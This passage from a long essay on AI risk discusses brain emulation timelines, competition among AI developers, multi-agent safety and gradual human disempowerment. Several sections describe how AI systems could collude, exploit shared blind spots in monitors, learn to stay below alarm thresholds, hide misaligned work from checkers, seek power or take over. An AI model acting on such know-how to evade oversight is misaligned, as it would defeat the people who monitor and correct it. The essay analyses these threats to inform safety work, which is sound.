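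Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could bring it forward. AI could too, within limits. According to the memo, even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and took over all the analysis, learning the neurons' rules would take 3 to 12 months, because neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human another 2 to 4. Done one after another, these steps would take 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong.

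According to the memo, emulations would also be expensive. Each would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are advanced AI chips, mainly because the chips have to hold data on every connection in memory. An emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run and think at most about five times as fast as a person. At the middle figure of $40,000 and the top speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000, about 40 times a senior office worker's hourly pay. These calculations are rough, and computing is getting cheaper. If its cost halved every two years, the gap would close in about 11 years. But AI would benefit just as much from cheaper computing, and it does not have to reproduce all the brain's biology.

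### Hanson and Shulman on the transition

If emulations did become cheap, their owners could copy them like any other software. They could train one emulated engineer and then run as many copies as the available computers allowed. In November 2008, during the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, Hanson and guest contributor Carl Shulman argued over how suddenly this would change the world.

Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail. News of the first success would attract enormous investment, and since there are probably few ways to emulate a brain, the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. It would then have to make its emulation cheaper, mostly through thousands of small improvements that rivals could discover or copy. Regulators and customers would need months or years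 to accept the product. Hanson expected the world economy to start growing much faster, with no single project controlling it.

Shulman thought the critical moment would come when running an emulated engineer cost less than employing a human one. The project could then copy its own best engineers and set them to work on better emulations. He described this with three quantities: s, the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations; h, the project's hardware; and e, the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The work builds up at the rate

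ds/dt = h × e(s),

where e(s) means that efficiency depends on how much work researchers have already done. As in the growth equation for AI, progress accelerates if each doubling of past work more than doubles efficiency. More hardware speeds it up in every case.

Suppose that 2,000 people needed ten years to make emulations cheaper than human engineers. With enough hardware for a million copies, the project could put in the same number of researcher-years in about a week. Duplicated effort would slow this down. If, as before, doubling the labour makes research only 1.5 times faster, ten years' progress would take about three months. That is still shorter than the lead Hanson was willing to allow.

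Hanson replied that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. A copy that does research could be earning a wage instead, so using it costs the project as much as hiring someone else's copy. Another contributor, James Miller, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman answered that the first project would have no reason to sell its copies early, because it might then lose control of the method. Hanson is right once there is a market in emulated workers. Before then, rivals can't hire a million copies of an expert engineer at any price, so Shulman's argument is stronger as long as the method stays secret.

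A shortage of hardware could still prevent a sudden transition. At 20,000 H100s each, a million emulations would need 20 billion. Under the projection behind the memo's estimates, the world will have the equivalent of about 100 million at the end of 2027, enough for 5,000 emulations. If emulation arrived 20 years later and the cost of computing had halved every two years, the same spending would pay for 5 million emulations, so a late breakthrough would meet a hardware overhang. For this reason, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is safer if it comes sooner, when slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

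### Who would gain?

Hanson thought the leading company might earn trillions of dollars and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Most emulations would be poor, because owners could always make another copy and competition would push wages down to the cost of the hardware. People who owned shares or land could become very rich, but those who lived by their work could not compete.

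Shulman doubted that the owners could keep their wealth. He imagined a data centre that runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The owner wants to delete the Alices to make room for the Bobs. The Alices are numerous, able and close to one another, and many other emulations expect the same fate, so they have strong reasons to resist. Property owners would be safe only if they could make whole populations of copies accept deletion. But anyone with that much control over emulations could also use them to take over the world.

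Hanson found this far too pessimistic. He pointed out that war has become rarer and that new technologies usually spread through trade. He also doubted that copies would stay united, since twins fight and political movements split. Shulman answered that a government could keep restoring its copies from saved versions before their loyalties changed. This might work for a short project, but not for copies that had to keep what they learned over many years.

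### How emulations could improve themselves

Emulated people who think like ordinary people, only faster and in greater numbers, could start an intelligence explosion, though they would not be one themselves. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon describes emulation as an unstable stage. If human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated researchers can design it faster, unless somebody stops them.

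Emulations could also try to improve themselves. Salamon compares the brain to badly organised program code, which is difficult to improve by design. Trial and error might still work, as it did for evolution. An emulation could copy itself a thousand times, make a different small change to each copy, test them all and keep the best. Even if 98 per cent of the changes did harm, about 20 copies would be better than the original. The best could replace the rest within minutes and start the next round, so a slightly more able mind would run the search each time.

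Testing would limit how fast emulations could be improved. If it took a month of experience to tell whether a copy was cleverer, an emulation running at five times human speed would need six days for each round. The tests would also measure ability rather than character, so after many rounds the winners could have motives that the original person would find appalling. Slower rounds would leave time to check for this, but anyone who took that time could lose to a rival who did not. The failed copies might be damaged people who suffer, and we might not want someone willing to create hundreds of them to become superintelligent.

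### Are copied humans safer than designed AI?

The main safety argument for emulation is that people already know roughly what humans want and how they behave. Salamon adds that emulated researchers could use their speed to be careful. The United States was about four years ahead of any other country in building the nuclear bomb. A lead that long would give emulations 4,000 years to think about safety if they ran at a thousand times human speed, or 20 years at the memo's limit of five times human speed.

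The memo finds the safety case for emulation weak. Developers can inspect and test an AI model in ways that nobody can yet inspect a brain, and nobody has seen how a person would behave after suddenly gaining many copies of themselves and enormous power. An inaccurate emulation might not even have the original person's character. The memo also estimates how much an early investment of $100 million would reduce existential risk. It puts the chance that the money would bring emulations in time to matter at about 0.3 per cent, and the chance that they would be useful and the world would pause AI development to wait for them at 1 per cent. It assumes that in this case they would lower existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of three in a million. Each figure is a guess, but several would have to be badly wrong for emulation to look like a good investment.

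Emulation research may also do net harm. Before they could complete an emulation, researchers would learn how single neurons adapt, how small circuits learn and which details matter. AI developers could use each of these discoveries at once, without waiting for anyone to understand the parts of the brain that make people kind or cautious. A project that got between 5 and 95 per cent of the way would then have made AI more capable without producing one trustworthy emulated person. Researchers might also be tempted to fill gaps in the data with machine learning, which might restore the missing abilities but not the human motives. Salamon similarly worries that better hardware, brain imaging and models of neurons would also speed up brain-like AI.

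This objection is strongest if intelligence is simple. If Byrnes is right that the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, researchers on a half-finished emulation project might discover it and give AI developers what they lack. If intelligence consists of thousands of parts, discovering a few would help them much less. People who favour emulation because they think intelligence is complex therefore have less reason to fear such leaks. The risk also depends on the kind of research, since a wiring map reveals less about how the brain learns than a good model of a neuron does. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day.

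Computer security would matter more for emulations than for most software. Someone who stole computing power could run more copies of themselves, and someone who stole an emulation would have captured a person. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computers, but could upset the balance of power between countries if computing power were easy to steal. Publishing the technology would help if computers were secure, because more groups would have it, but could make matters worse if they weren't. In 2014 they leaned towards publishing. AI systems can now break into test networks that human experts have hardened, which makes it harder to rely on owners being able to protect their computers.

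Emulation would also let a dictator rule without depending on soldiers or officials who might refuse an order, which no government has ever been able to do. Shulman imagined a state that scans only a few loyal experts, tests their copies exhaustively and puts them in charge of its weapons and surveillance. Emulations would have human motives, but that offers little protection here because the danger comes from human motives.

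### Copying what people write

While researchers were still mapping fly brains, AI developers found something easier to copy, the text that people produce. Nobody had to explain how people argue, joke or write programs, because training on enough examples reproduced much of that behaviour. Text was also easier to collect than recordings of neural activity, which require surgery or a microscope.

The result is a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. The weakness of this approach, as the diary example shows, is that a model has to guess wherever the text gives no information. But a model trained on millions of people's writing has far fewer gaps than one trained on a single diary, and most employers do not need a worker with a particular person's childhood memories.

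This outcome supports half of the original argument, since copying can be the quicker route when a mind is too complex to design. But the last premise, that no other route is quicker, now looks false because it rested on the assumption that the thing to copy was the brain. Further training has also taken text-trained models beyond the best mathematicians, while a faithful emulation would start with the limits of the person it copied.

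Language models lack the safety advantage of emulations. An emulation would behave like a person for the same reasons the person does, so its good behaviour in familiar situations would be some evidence of how it would behave in new ones. A language model can respond as kindly as a person would, but for quite different reasons. However, it has absorbed a great deal about what people value, and researchers can study it without killing anyone, whereas a brain scan detailed enough for emulation would kill the person scanned.

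Companies may well train AI on brain data as they have on text. A company with recordings from thousands of brains could train an AI to predict them, and might obtain useful abilities from very incomplete data before it could emulate any of those brains. Emulation would still come first if AI stalled below human level for decades because the missing abilities left no usable trace in anything people write, say or do, and if a scan of a dead brain still captured those abilities.

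## When would there be many superhuman systems, and would that be safer?

At the end of 2026, several companies have AI of roughly equal ability. If that lasted until AI was well beyond the human level, the outcome would be multipolar, and some people hope that the systems would then keep one another in check. Only systems with different designs and aims count as separate for that purpose, because a million copies of one model might all have the same aims and fail in the same way.

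### What lets one developer pull ahead

In the 2008 debate about foom, Hanson asked how far the best of several competing firms, such as makers of lawnmowers or mobile phones, usually gets ahead of the rest. He listed 15 factors that affect the size of the lead (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky). Leads tend to be large when success depends on a few crucial choices, when some firms have far more resources, and when winning once makes it easier to win again. They tend to be small when firms can see what their rivals are doing, follow the same standards or buy parts from one another. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry had many winners. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked much more easily by the time farming and industry arose.

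Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others. One was how quickly a firm's product helps make the next version. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Another was whether only one competitor can hold a resource. For example, an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

The more discoveries AI requires, the less far ahead a developer can get by luck. Suppose it requires four, and each developer has a 50 per cent chance of making each one by a certain date. A typical developer will make two, give or take one, so luck can easily put somebody far ahead. If AI requires 10,000 small discoveries, a typical developer will make 5,000, give or take 50, and all the developers will be within a few per cent of one another. This is why Hanson, who thought that ability comes from many small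 insights, expected many developers to advance together.

But complexity also favours whoever can pay for the most research. Suppose extra money gives one company a 60 per cent chance of making each discovery before its poorer rival does. If there are four discoveries to make, the rival would still finish ahead about 18 per cent of the time. If there are 10,000, the richer company would make about 6,000 of them and practically always win. Complexity therefore produces many evenly matched developers only if many can afford the research, or if they learn from one another's results.

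Tomasik quotes Anders Sandberg's related argument that a project needs more kinds of specialist as knowledge grows, so a group can't get far ahead in every area and stay small. This makes it unlikely that a handful of people working in a basement could overtake the rest of the world. The argument is less reassuring about a large AI company, especially one whose own models can do the specialists' work.

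A simple recipe is easy to copy, so whoever finds it could have a long lead or almost none, depending on how well they keep it secret. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, predicts that developers will keep discoveries secret if they gain more by using them than by selling them. A self-improving AI would create that incentive, because each discovery would help the AI's owner make the next one.

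The number of groups that could build a superhuman system also depends on how much computing power it needs. A method that ran on one gaming graphics card, as Byrnes expects, could spread widely after a leak. If the method needed a $10 billion data centre, few could use it even if its inventor published everything. And if it kept improving with more hardware, the leader could spend its profits on more chips and extend its lead.

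### How growth stretches a lead

Fast progress makes a short lead more important, and it is easy to calculate by how much. If capability doubles every T months, a rival that is L months behind has

2^(−L/T)

times the leader's capability. For a rival three months behind, this gives:

| Time for capability to double | Rival's capability compared with the leader's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% |
| 6 months | 71% |
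| 2 months | 35% |
| 1 month | 12.5% |

If capability doubles every year, a rival three months behind the leader is about 16 per cent less capable, which it might offset with better marketing or a lower price. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable as that rival. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses six months as the recent doubling time for AI software and considers one or two months plausible once AI does the research.

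Under the table's assumptions, the rival stays three months behind while everything else speeds up. If copying sped up as much as discovery, the lag would shrink too. As the doubling time fell from a year to a month, the lag would fall from three months to about a week, and the rival would still be only 16 per cent weaker.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could dominate even if AI improved smoothly and many projects took part. If AI made technology advance 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth 30 years at the old pace. If it advanced 100 times as fast, a lead of less than four months would be worth as much. Kokotajlo thought that 30-year leads had let countries dominate others in the past, and that a leading project could keep its lead partly by hoarding innovations. The argument fails if innovations also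 leak ten or more times as fast.

Magnus Vinding, who sides with Hanson, points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that growth could be fast without being concentrated if a whole economy of machines sped up together. This is most likely if developers depend on one another for chips, data and customers, because a leader's gains also help its suppliers. A company that could make everything it needed would have less reason to share.

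Sytsma modelled competition between a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a group of countries. In the model, better technology is used more widely, which teaches the developer how to improve it and brings in income to pay for more hardware. These effects widen the gap between the two sides, while imitation narrows it. In about 21 per cent of 4,000 simulations, the two sides moved back towards equality. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

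These shares are not probabilities, as Sytsma acknowledges. The most important parameter determines whether a technology lead grows or shrinks by itself, and the simulations drew it evenly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5. The lead grows in five-eighths of that range, so most simulations strongly favoured dominance from the start. Of the 2,024 that ended with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a lead that grew by itself. The other 82 are more informative, because they show that income and hardware can create a lasting lead without any intelligence explosion.

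The model also suggests that the cause of a lead affects how well restrictions can contain it. Sytsma tested a strong set of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, starting when its income was five times the follower's. They prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where the lead came from investment and use, but in only 12 per cent of cases where the technology lead was self-reinforcing.

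A ceiling on intelligence would limit all these leads. If the leader reached the ceiling, a rival three months behind would catch up three months later, unless the leader had used those months to stop it. Many equal systems are therefore more likely if the range of intelligence is narrow, because the leader has less room to pull away.

### How far apart developers are now

The leading AI companies have models of similar capability. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

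Different companies lead on different tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, reported on 4 September that GPT-6 Astra fully answered 33.2 per cent of questions about long professional documents, against 26.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. But on the same firm's overall index in November, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points and GPT-6.2 Astra came second. The standard version of Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, so not every rich company matches the leaders.

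Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading closed models. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. The lag is longer for hacking. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model only matched the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier.

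Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September, open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed models on the length of tasks they could complete. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. If it doubled every month and the lag stayed the same, closed models could do tasks 21 times as long.

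The record so far fits Hanson's picture of leaks and imitation. But it covers only released models, and companies also have internal ones. A company that kept its best automated AI researcher to itself could gain a lead that no public ranking would show.

### Many services instead of one mind

Even a single company might build many systems rather than one superhuman mind. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler described a future of "Comprehensive AI Services", in which superintelligent abilities come from many systems that each do a limited task. One might design a chip, another test the design and a third plan the factory. Together they could far outperform any human team, though none would need goals beyond its own task.

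This picture is more plausible if intelligence is complex and consists of many separate skills, because developers can then build each skill separately and sell it as soon as it works. It is less plausible if intelligence is simple, because one general learner could then replace most of the specialists. Language models are partial evidence against Drexler's view, since the same model can write code, translate and answer legal questions. But companies increasingly run them as teams of agents with different tools and instructions, which seems closer to what he described.

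Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on Drexler's idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could divide up the work, a second search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends. The first would then combine the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

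Tomašev and colleagues make an economic argument that most jobs do not need the best available model, so businesses will pay for cheaper specialists. They expect standard ways for agents to communicate to make those specialists easier to combine. They also argued that single agents have uneven skills, and noted that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. This second argument is now weaker, because by September 2026 Mozilla reported that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, which lets one agent do more of the work by itself. The cost argument remains, because even a very capable model may be too expensive for routine work.

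Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork's abilities might build up gradually, but could also jump when somebody introduces a better way to divide work among the agents. Developers might miss such a jump if they tested only one agent at a time. To catch it, they would have to look for tasks that a group can do but no member can do alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working together.

One reason to prefer many agents, according to the same work, is that people can record the messages between agents and control what each may do, whereas the reasoning inside one large model is hard to inspect. Tomašev and colleagues propose a closed market in which every agent has a registered owner, pays a deposit that it loses if it misbehaves, and stops trading when an automatic alarm goes off. This would work best while each agent remained too limited to do much harm alone. If each agent were superhuman,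 records of their messages might reveal little about their plans.

Such a market would also need a central authority to run it. A few people, or the agents themselves, could gain control of that authority and then switch off the safeguards or turn them against others. Making many systems safe this way could bring back the single point of failure that people hoped to avoid.

### Would the systems check one another?

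AIs with conflicting aims have some reason to expose each other's misconduct, because each gains when people discover that the other is cheating. Developers can also use one company's model to inspect the work of another company's model faster than any human could. If one system breaks down or turns against its users, the others may be able to contain it.

How much this helps depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose each checker misses one dangerous action in ten. Three independent checkers would all miss the same action only one time in a thousand. But suppose each checker's overall miss rate stays the same, while 5 per cent of dangerous actions fall into a blind spot that all three share. Even if their other misses are independent, all three would miss just over 5 per cent of dangerous actions, about 50 times as many. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind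 spot would still leave that 5 per cent undetected.

Shared blind spots are likely because AI companies use similar methods and train on much of the same text. They are also hard to notice. The Gradient Institute warns that when every agent makes the same mistake with high confidence, a human operator sees several checks that all agree. Developers could reduce the problem by using checkers that different teams trained in different ways. They could also plant known errors and count how often every checker misses the same one, although this only reveals blind spots for the kinds of error they think to plant.

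Collusion is a different danger, because colluding systems may see the problem and stay silent. They can collude without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high just by watching the market. Two AI systems that inspect each other every day could similarly learn that neither benefits from reporting the other.

People can make this harder by rewarding an AI for accurate reports, replacing the inspectors often and searching records for suspicious patterns. Tomašev and colleagues advise keeping some alarm thresholds secret, since capable agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. These measures resemble those people use against price-fixing and fraud, and should work fairly well against AI that is no better at hiding its actions than people are at finding them. They offer much less protection against systems that understand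 the monitoring better than its designers do.

Having many systems also helps only if a catastrophe requires several to fail. Suppose ten systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong each year. If a disaster requires all ten to fail, it will practically never happen. If any one system can cause it, perhaps by releasing an engineered virus, the chance is nearly 10 per cent a year. Having many systems is therefore safer where defence is easier than attack, and more dangerous where one attacker can do damage that all the defenders together cannot undo.

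### Arms races

A close race can tempt both sides to act violently. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a scenario in which everyone expects the United States to reach superintelligence three months before China. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, the United States has a strong reason to use it at once, and China might consider attacking American data centres before the three months are over.

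Tomasik points out that the United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union. This is only partly reassuring, because a country with superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals without killing anyone, which would be easier to justify than a nuclear attack. An agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence would reduce the fear of coming second if each side could verify what the other was building.

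The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes a faster route to disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to destroy the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Leaving the final decision to people might not prevent this if they see the same false alarm and have orders to retaliate. Better detectors would make the accident less likely, but the danger also comes from the policy of destroying the other country in response to any attack.

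### Critch's production web

In Critch's main example, which involves no war, AI tools learn to manage companies, and firms that use them make decisions and close deals faster. Other firms have to adopt the tools or fall behind. After a while, automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade mostly with one another, in what Critch calls a "production web". They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators find it hard to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, everyone depends on them and nobody can shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

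Critch tells the story in several versions. AI replaces managers before engineers in one version and engineers first in another. In some, companies stop using human banks because they are too slow, and in others the banks automate themselves. The ending is the same because competition rewards whoever removes the slow human step. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going, and someone else can always take the lead. Similarly, if one company were corrected or closed, another could take its place.

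One objection is that the companies' owners need to breathe too, so if each company's AI really served its owners, it would protect the air or at least warn them. It could also help them negotiate with other companies, since none of the owners wants this outcome. On this view, Critch's story is mostly about ordinary misalignment, and solving that problem would prevent the disaster however many companies there were.

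Competition could weaken the owners' control even if every AI followed instructions. Suppose a board reviews its AI's major decisions each week, while a rival's board reviews them once a year. The first company loses business because its AI has to wait for approval, so the board tells it to stop waiting. The AI obeys, and then has to guess what the owners want in situations they never considered. Every board might prefer that they all slow down together, but a company that slowed down alone would lose business.

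The strength of this pressure depends on how much it costs to look after people. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the other spends 1 per cent of its investment budget on human needs and grows by 29.7 per cent. After 20 years, the second is only about 5 per cent smaller. If it spends 10 per cent, it is 37 per cent smaller. Feeding people and keeping the air clean might cost a very rich economy less than 1 per cent, so companies that paid for this would lose little ground to competitors. Waiting for human approval could slow growth far more if machines can make thousands of decisions in the time a person takes to read one.

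The objection therefore gives more reason to doubt extinction than to doubt a loss of human control. Critch proposes not only aligning each AI but also reducing the competitive pressure, through agreements and institutions that let competitors cooperate. Aligned AI could help design such agreements, but companies and governments would have to want them before too much power had passed to systems that no longer consult anyone.

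### Would a balance last?

Tomasik thinks many systems at similar levels might keep a balance of power "at least for a while", but that a single power would probably replace them in the end. Human rulers always risk rebellion by their servants, but a ruling AI would face little such risk because it could reprogram its servants to want to obey. Competition can also end at any time, when one side wins or all sides agree to stop, and Tomasik doubts it would start again. The same could happen in Hanson's economy of emulated workers.

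An agreement among AI systems would be much better than a war between them, but it might not protect people. Two superintelligent systems could divide the world's resources and leave humans with nothing, just as two empires can settle a border without asking the people who live there. People could insist on a share while the systems still depended on them for electricity, chips and legal rights. Once the systems no longer needed them, people would have to rely on at least one system that cared about them and was strong enough to make the others keep the agreement.

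## What existential risk remains if AI advances slowly or levels off near human ability?

Slow progress would give people time to notice problems, and a ceiling near human ability would rule out a machine that could outthink everybody. The two cases are separate because slow progress can still take AI far beyond us if the ceiling is high. In both cases, arguments for existential risk that rely on a sudden leap become much weaker, but several others still apply.

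| Danger | Slow progress, high ceiling | Ceiling near human ability |
|---|---|---|
| One system outwits everyone within days | Unlikely | Practically impossible |
| Many misaligned systems gain power together | Possible | Possible if they are very numerous |
| The economy and the state stop needing people | Possible | Possible if machines cost less than workers |
| Small harms build up until society collapses | Possible | Possible |

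### Power-seeking without a sudden takeoff

Carlsmith argues that misaligned AI could be a serious risk even without a fast, discontinuous or concentrated takeoff, and even if AI never improves itself. In this argument, six things would have to happen by 2070. People become able to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They have strong incentives to build it. Making systems that never seek power in unintended ways turns out to be much harder than making systems that only look safe. Some of the systems in use then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Together, these systems permanently disempower humanity. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year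 later.

To show why people might use such systems despite the danger, Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but would take power if they had the chance. When a pandemic begins, people find it hard to refuse their help. Politicians and companies that use the chimpanzees beat those that don't, so the chimpanzees gain influence in more and more places.

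Slow progress weakens the argument that misaligned AI poses an existential risk, because developers can find and correct misalignment in many earlier systems. For the risk to remain, misalignment would have to be both widespread and hard to fix. The argument is weaker still if AI levels off near human ability. An AI that lies no better than a skilled fraudster can fool people, but auditors catch skilled fraudsters fairly often. The danger would then come mainly from the number of AI systems and the amount of work people had handed over to them.

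### A million copies at ten times human speed

Suppose that AI levels off at the ability of a good professional. Suppose also that the available computers can run a million copies, that each copy thinks ten times as fast as a person, and that it works the same hours. In a year the copies do

1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million person-years of thinking.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years (Grace, 2022, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*). If that came to 300,000 person-years, the AI copies could do the same amount of thinking in 11 days. But they could not build a bomb that quickly, because the project also had to construct factories and produce nuclear material.

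Ten million person-years is only about 0.3 per cent of the work that the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers do in a year. Grace points out that the argument for AI takeover usually leaves out how much thinking AI systems do in total, although this may decide the outcome. AI systems that together did slightly more thinking than one genius could not take over the world, but systems that did as much as a million human civilisations probably could.

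A limit on AI's intelligence doesn't limit its share of the world's mental work, because the number of copies can still grow. If that number doubled every two years, the copies would do as much thinking as all human workers after about 17 years.

Copies may also cooperate better than people do, partly because, as Carlsmith notes, they could share information much more effectively. If the original million copies were misaligned and spent 1 per cent of their time on their own aims, they would put in 100,000 person-years a year, about as much labour as the Manhattan Project used. But they would have to hide this from everyone who checked their work. Their similarity would also help the checkers, since catching one copy cheating would cast suspicion on all the others.

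### How much would a small advantage be worth?

Grace doubts that being somewhat cleverer than people would give an AI much power, because human power rests mostly on shared knowledge. A Stone Age genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average modern American can order drinks from across the ocean. Likewise, being twice as clever as any human would not give an AI technology twice as good as ours. It could only earn a larger share of the technology that everyone uses.

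By the estimates Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is some evidence that an AI slightly smarter than people would not gain much power. The AI's earnings might also go to its owner. It might lack legal rights, and employers might prefer a slightly less able person whom they could trust. It would also compete with people who use AI tools. An AI that made art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of 2022.

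These are good reasons to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could overpower humanity, but much weaker reasons to doubt that millions of systems could. Grace thinks AI would probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. If power comes from taking part in a society's work, people could also lose power once machines did most of that work.

Grace's comparison with corporations raises the same issue. A large company can do things that no individual can, pursues goals that differ from most people's, and seeks power, yet few people consider companies an existential threat. One explanation is that companies are made up of people, who can refuse to do something terrible. That protection would disappear if AI replaced the staff. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no way to show that catastrophe is overwhelmingly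 likely.

### How society could stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a slow loss of power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they cannot function without human labour and thought. As AI takes over that work, these systems stop needing people and people's ability to steer them weakens, even if no AI rebels or disobeys.

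Most economic production is currently by people and for people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of output for over a century. If AI does the work instead, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to faster rivals, as in Critch's production web. Taxes and labour laws add to the cost of a human worker but not of an AI system. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers more dependent on AI.

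Rising wages and incomes could be misleading early signs. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. People might also keep getting richer while their share of the world's income shrinks. Suppose they start with all of that income, and their income then grows by 1 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 5 per cent. After 50 years they are 64 per cent richer, but their share has fallen to 14 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines then outbid people for land and energy, so that people can't afford even necessities.

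Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers would eventually have none left, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, an idea could spread because it suited those systems, even if it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions could later bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

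States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given governments a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Tax on AI profits could have the same effect. Automated police and armies, like Shulman's loyal emulations, might never refuse an order to shoot protesters. If AI wrote and interpreted the laws, citizens might need its help to understand their rights.

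Kulveit and colleagues argue that when even a healthy state tries to repair a bad economy, it can move the problem into politics. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody needs to go hungry. But citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them, while AI companies can spend their profits lobbying it.

This process could happen even if AI were no smarter than a competent person, as long as it was cheaper. Aligning each system with its owner would not be enough to prevent it, because every company and ministry could get what it asked for while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

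### Where the argument could fail

People can have political power without working. Pensioners pay less tax than workers in many countries, but politicians try hard to please them. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the money arrived. A country that protected voting rights and spread the ownership of AI early might do equally well. The example of pensioners is less reassuring, though, because younger people expect to be old one day and so have a reason to protect them. AI systems and their owners would have no such reason to protect the unemployed.

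States may also go on needing people. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the idea that human-level AI would lead to a bureaucracy without humans. If this is right, officials would keep some ability to resist bad orders. But this would protect people's influence over the state more than their influence over the economy.

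Another objection to gradual scenarios is that they assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). AI depends on chip factories, power stations and customers, all of which need a fairly stable society. Mass unemployment could cause a depression or a revolt that stopped AI development long before machines could manage without people.

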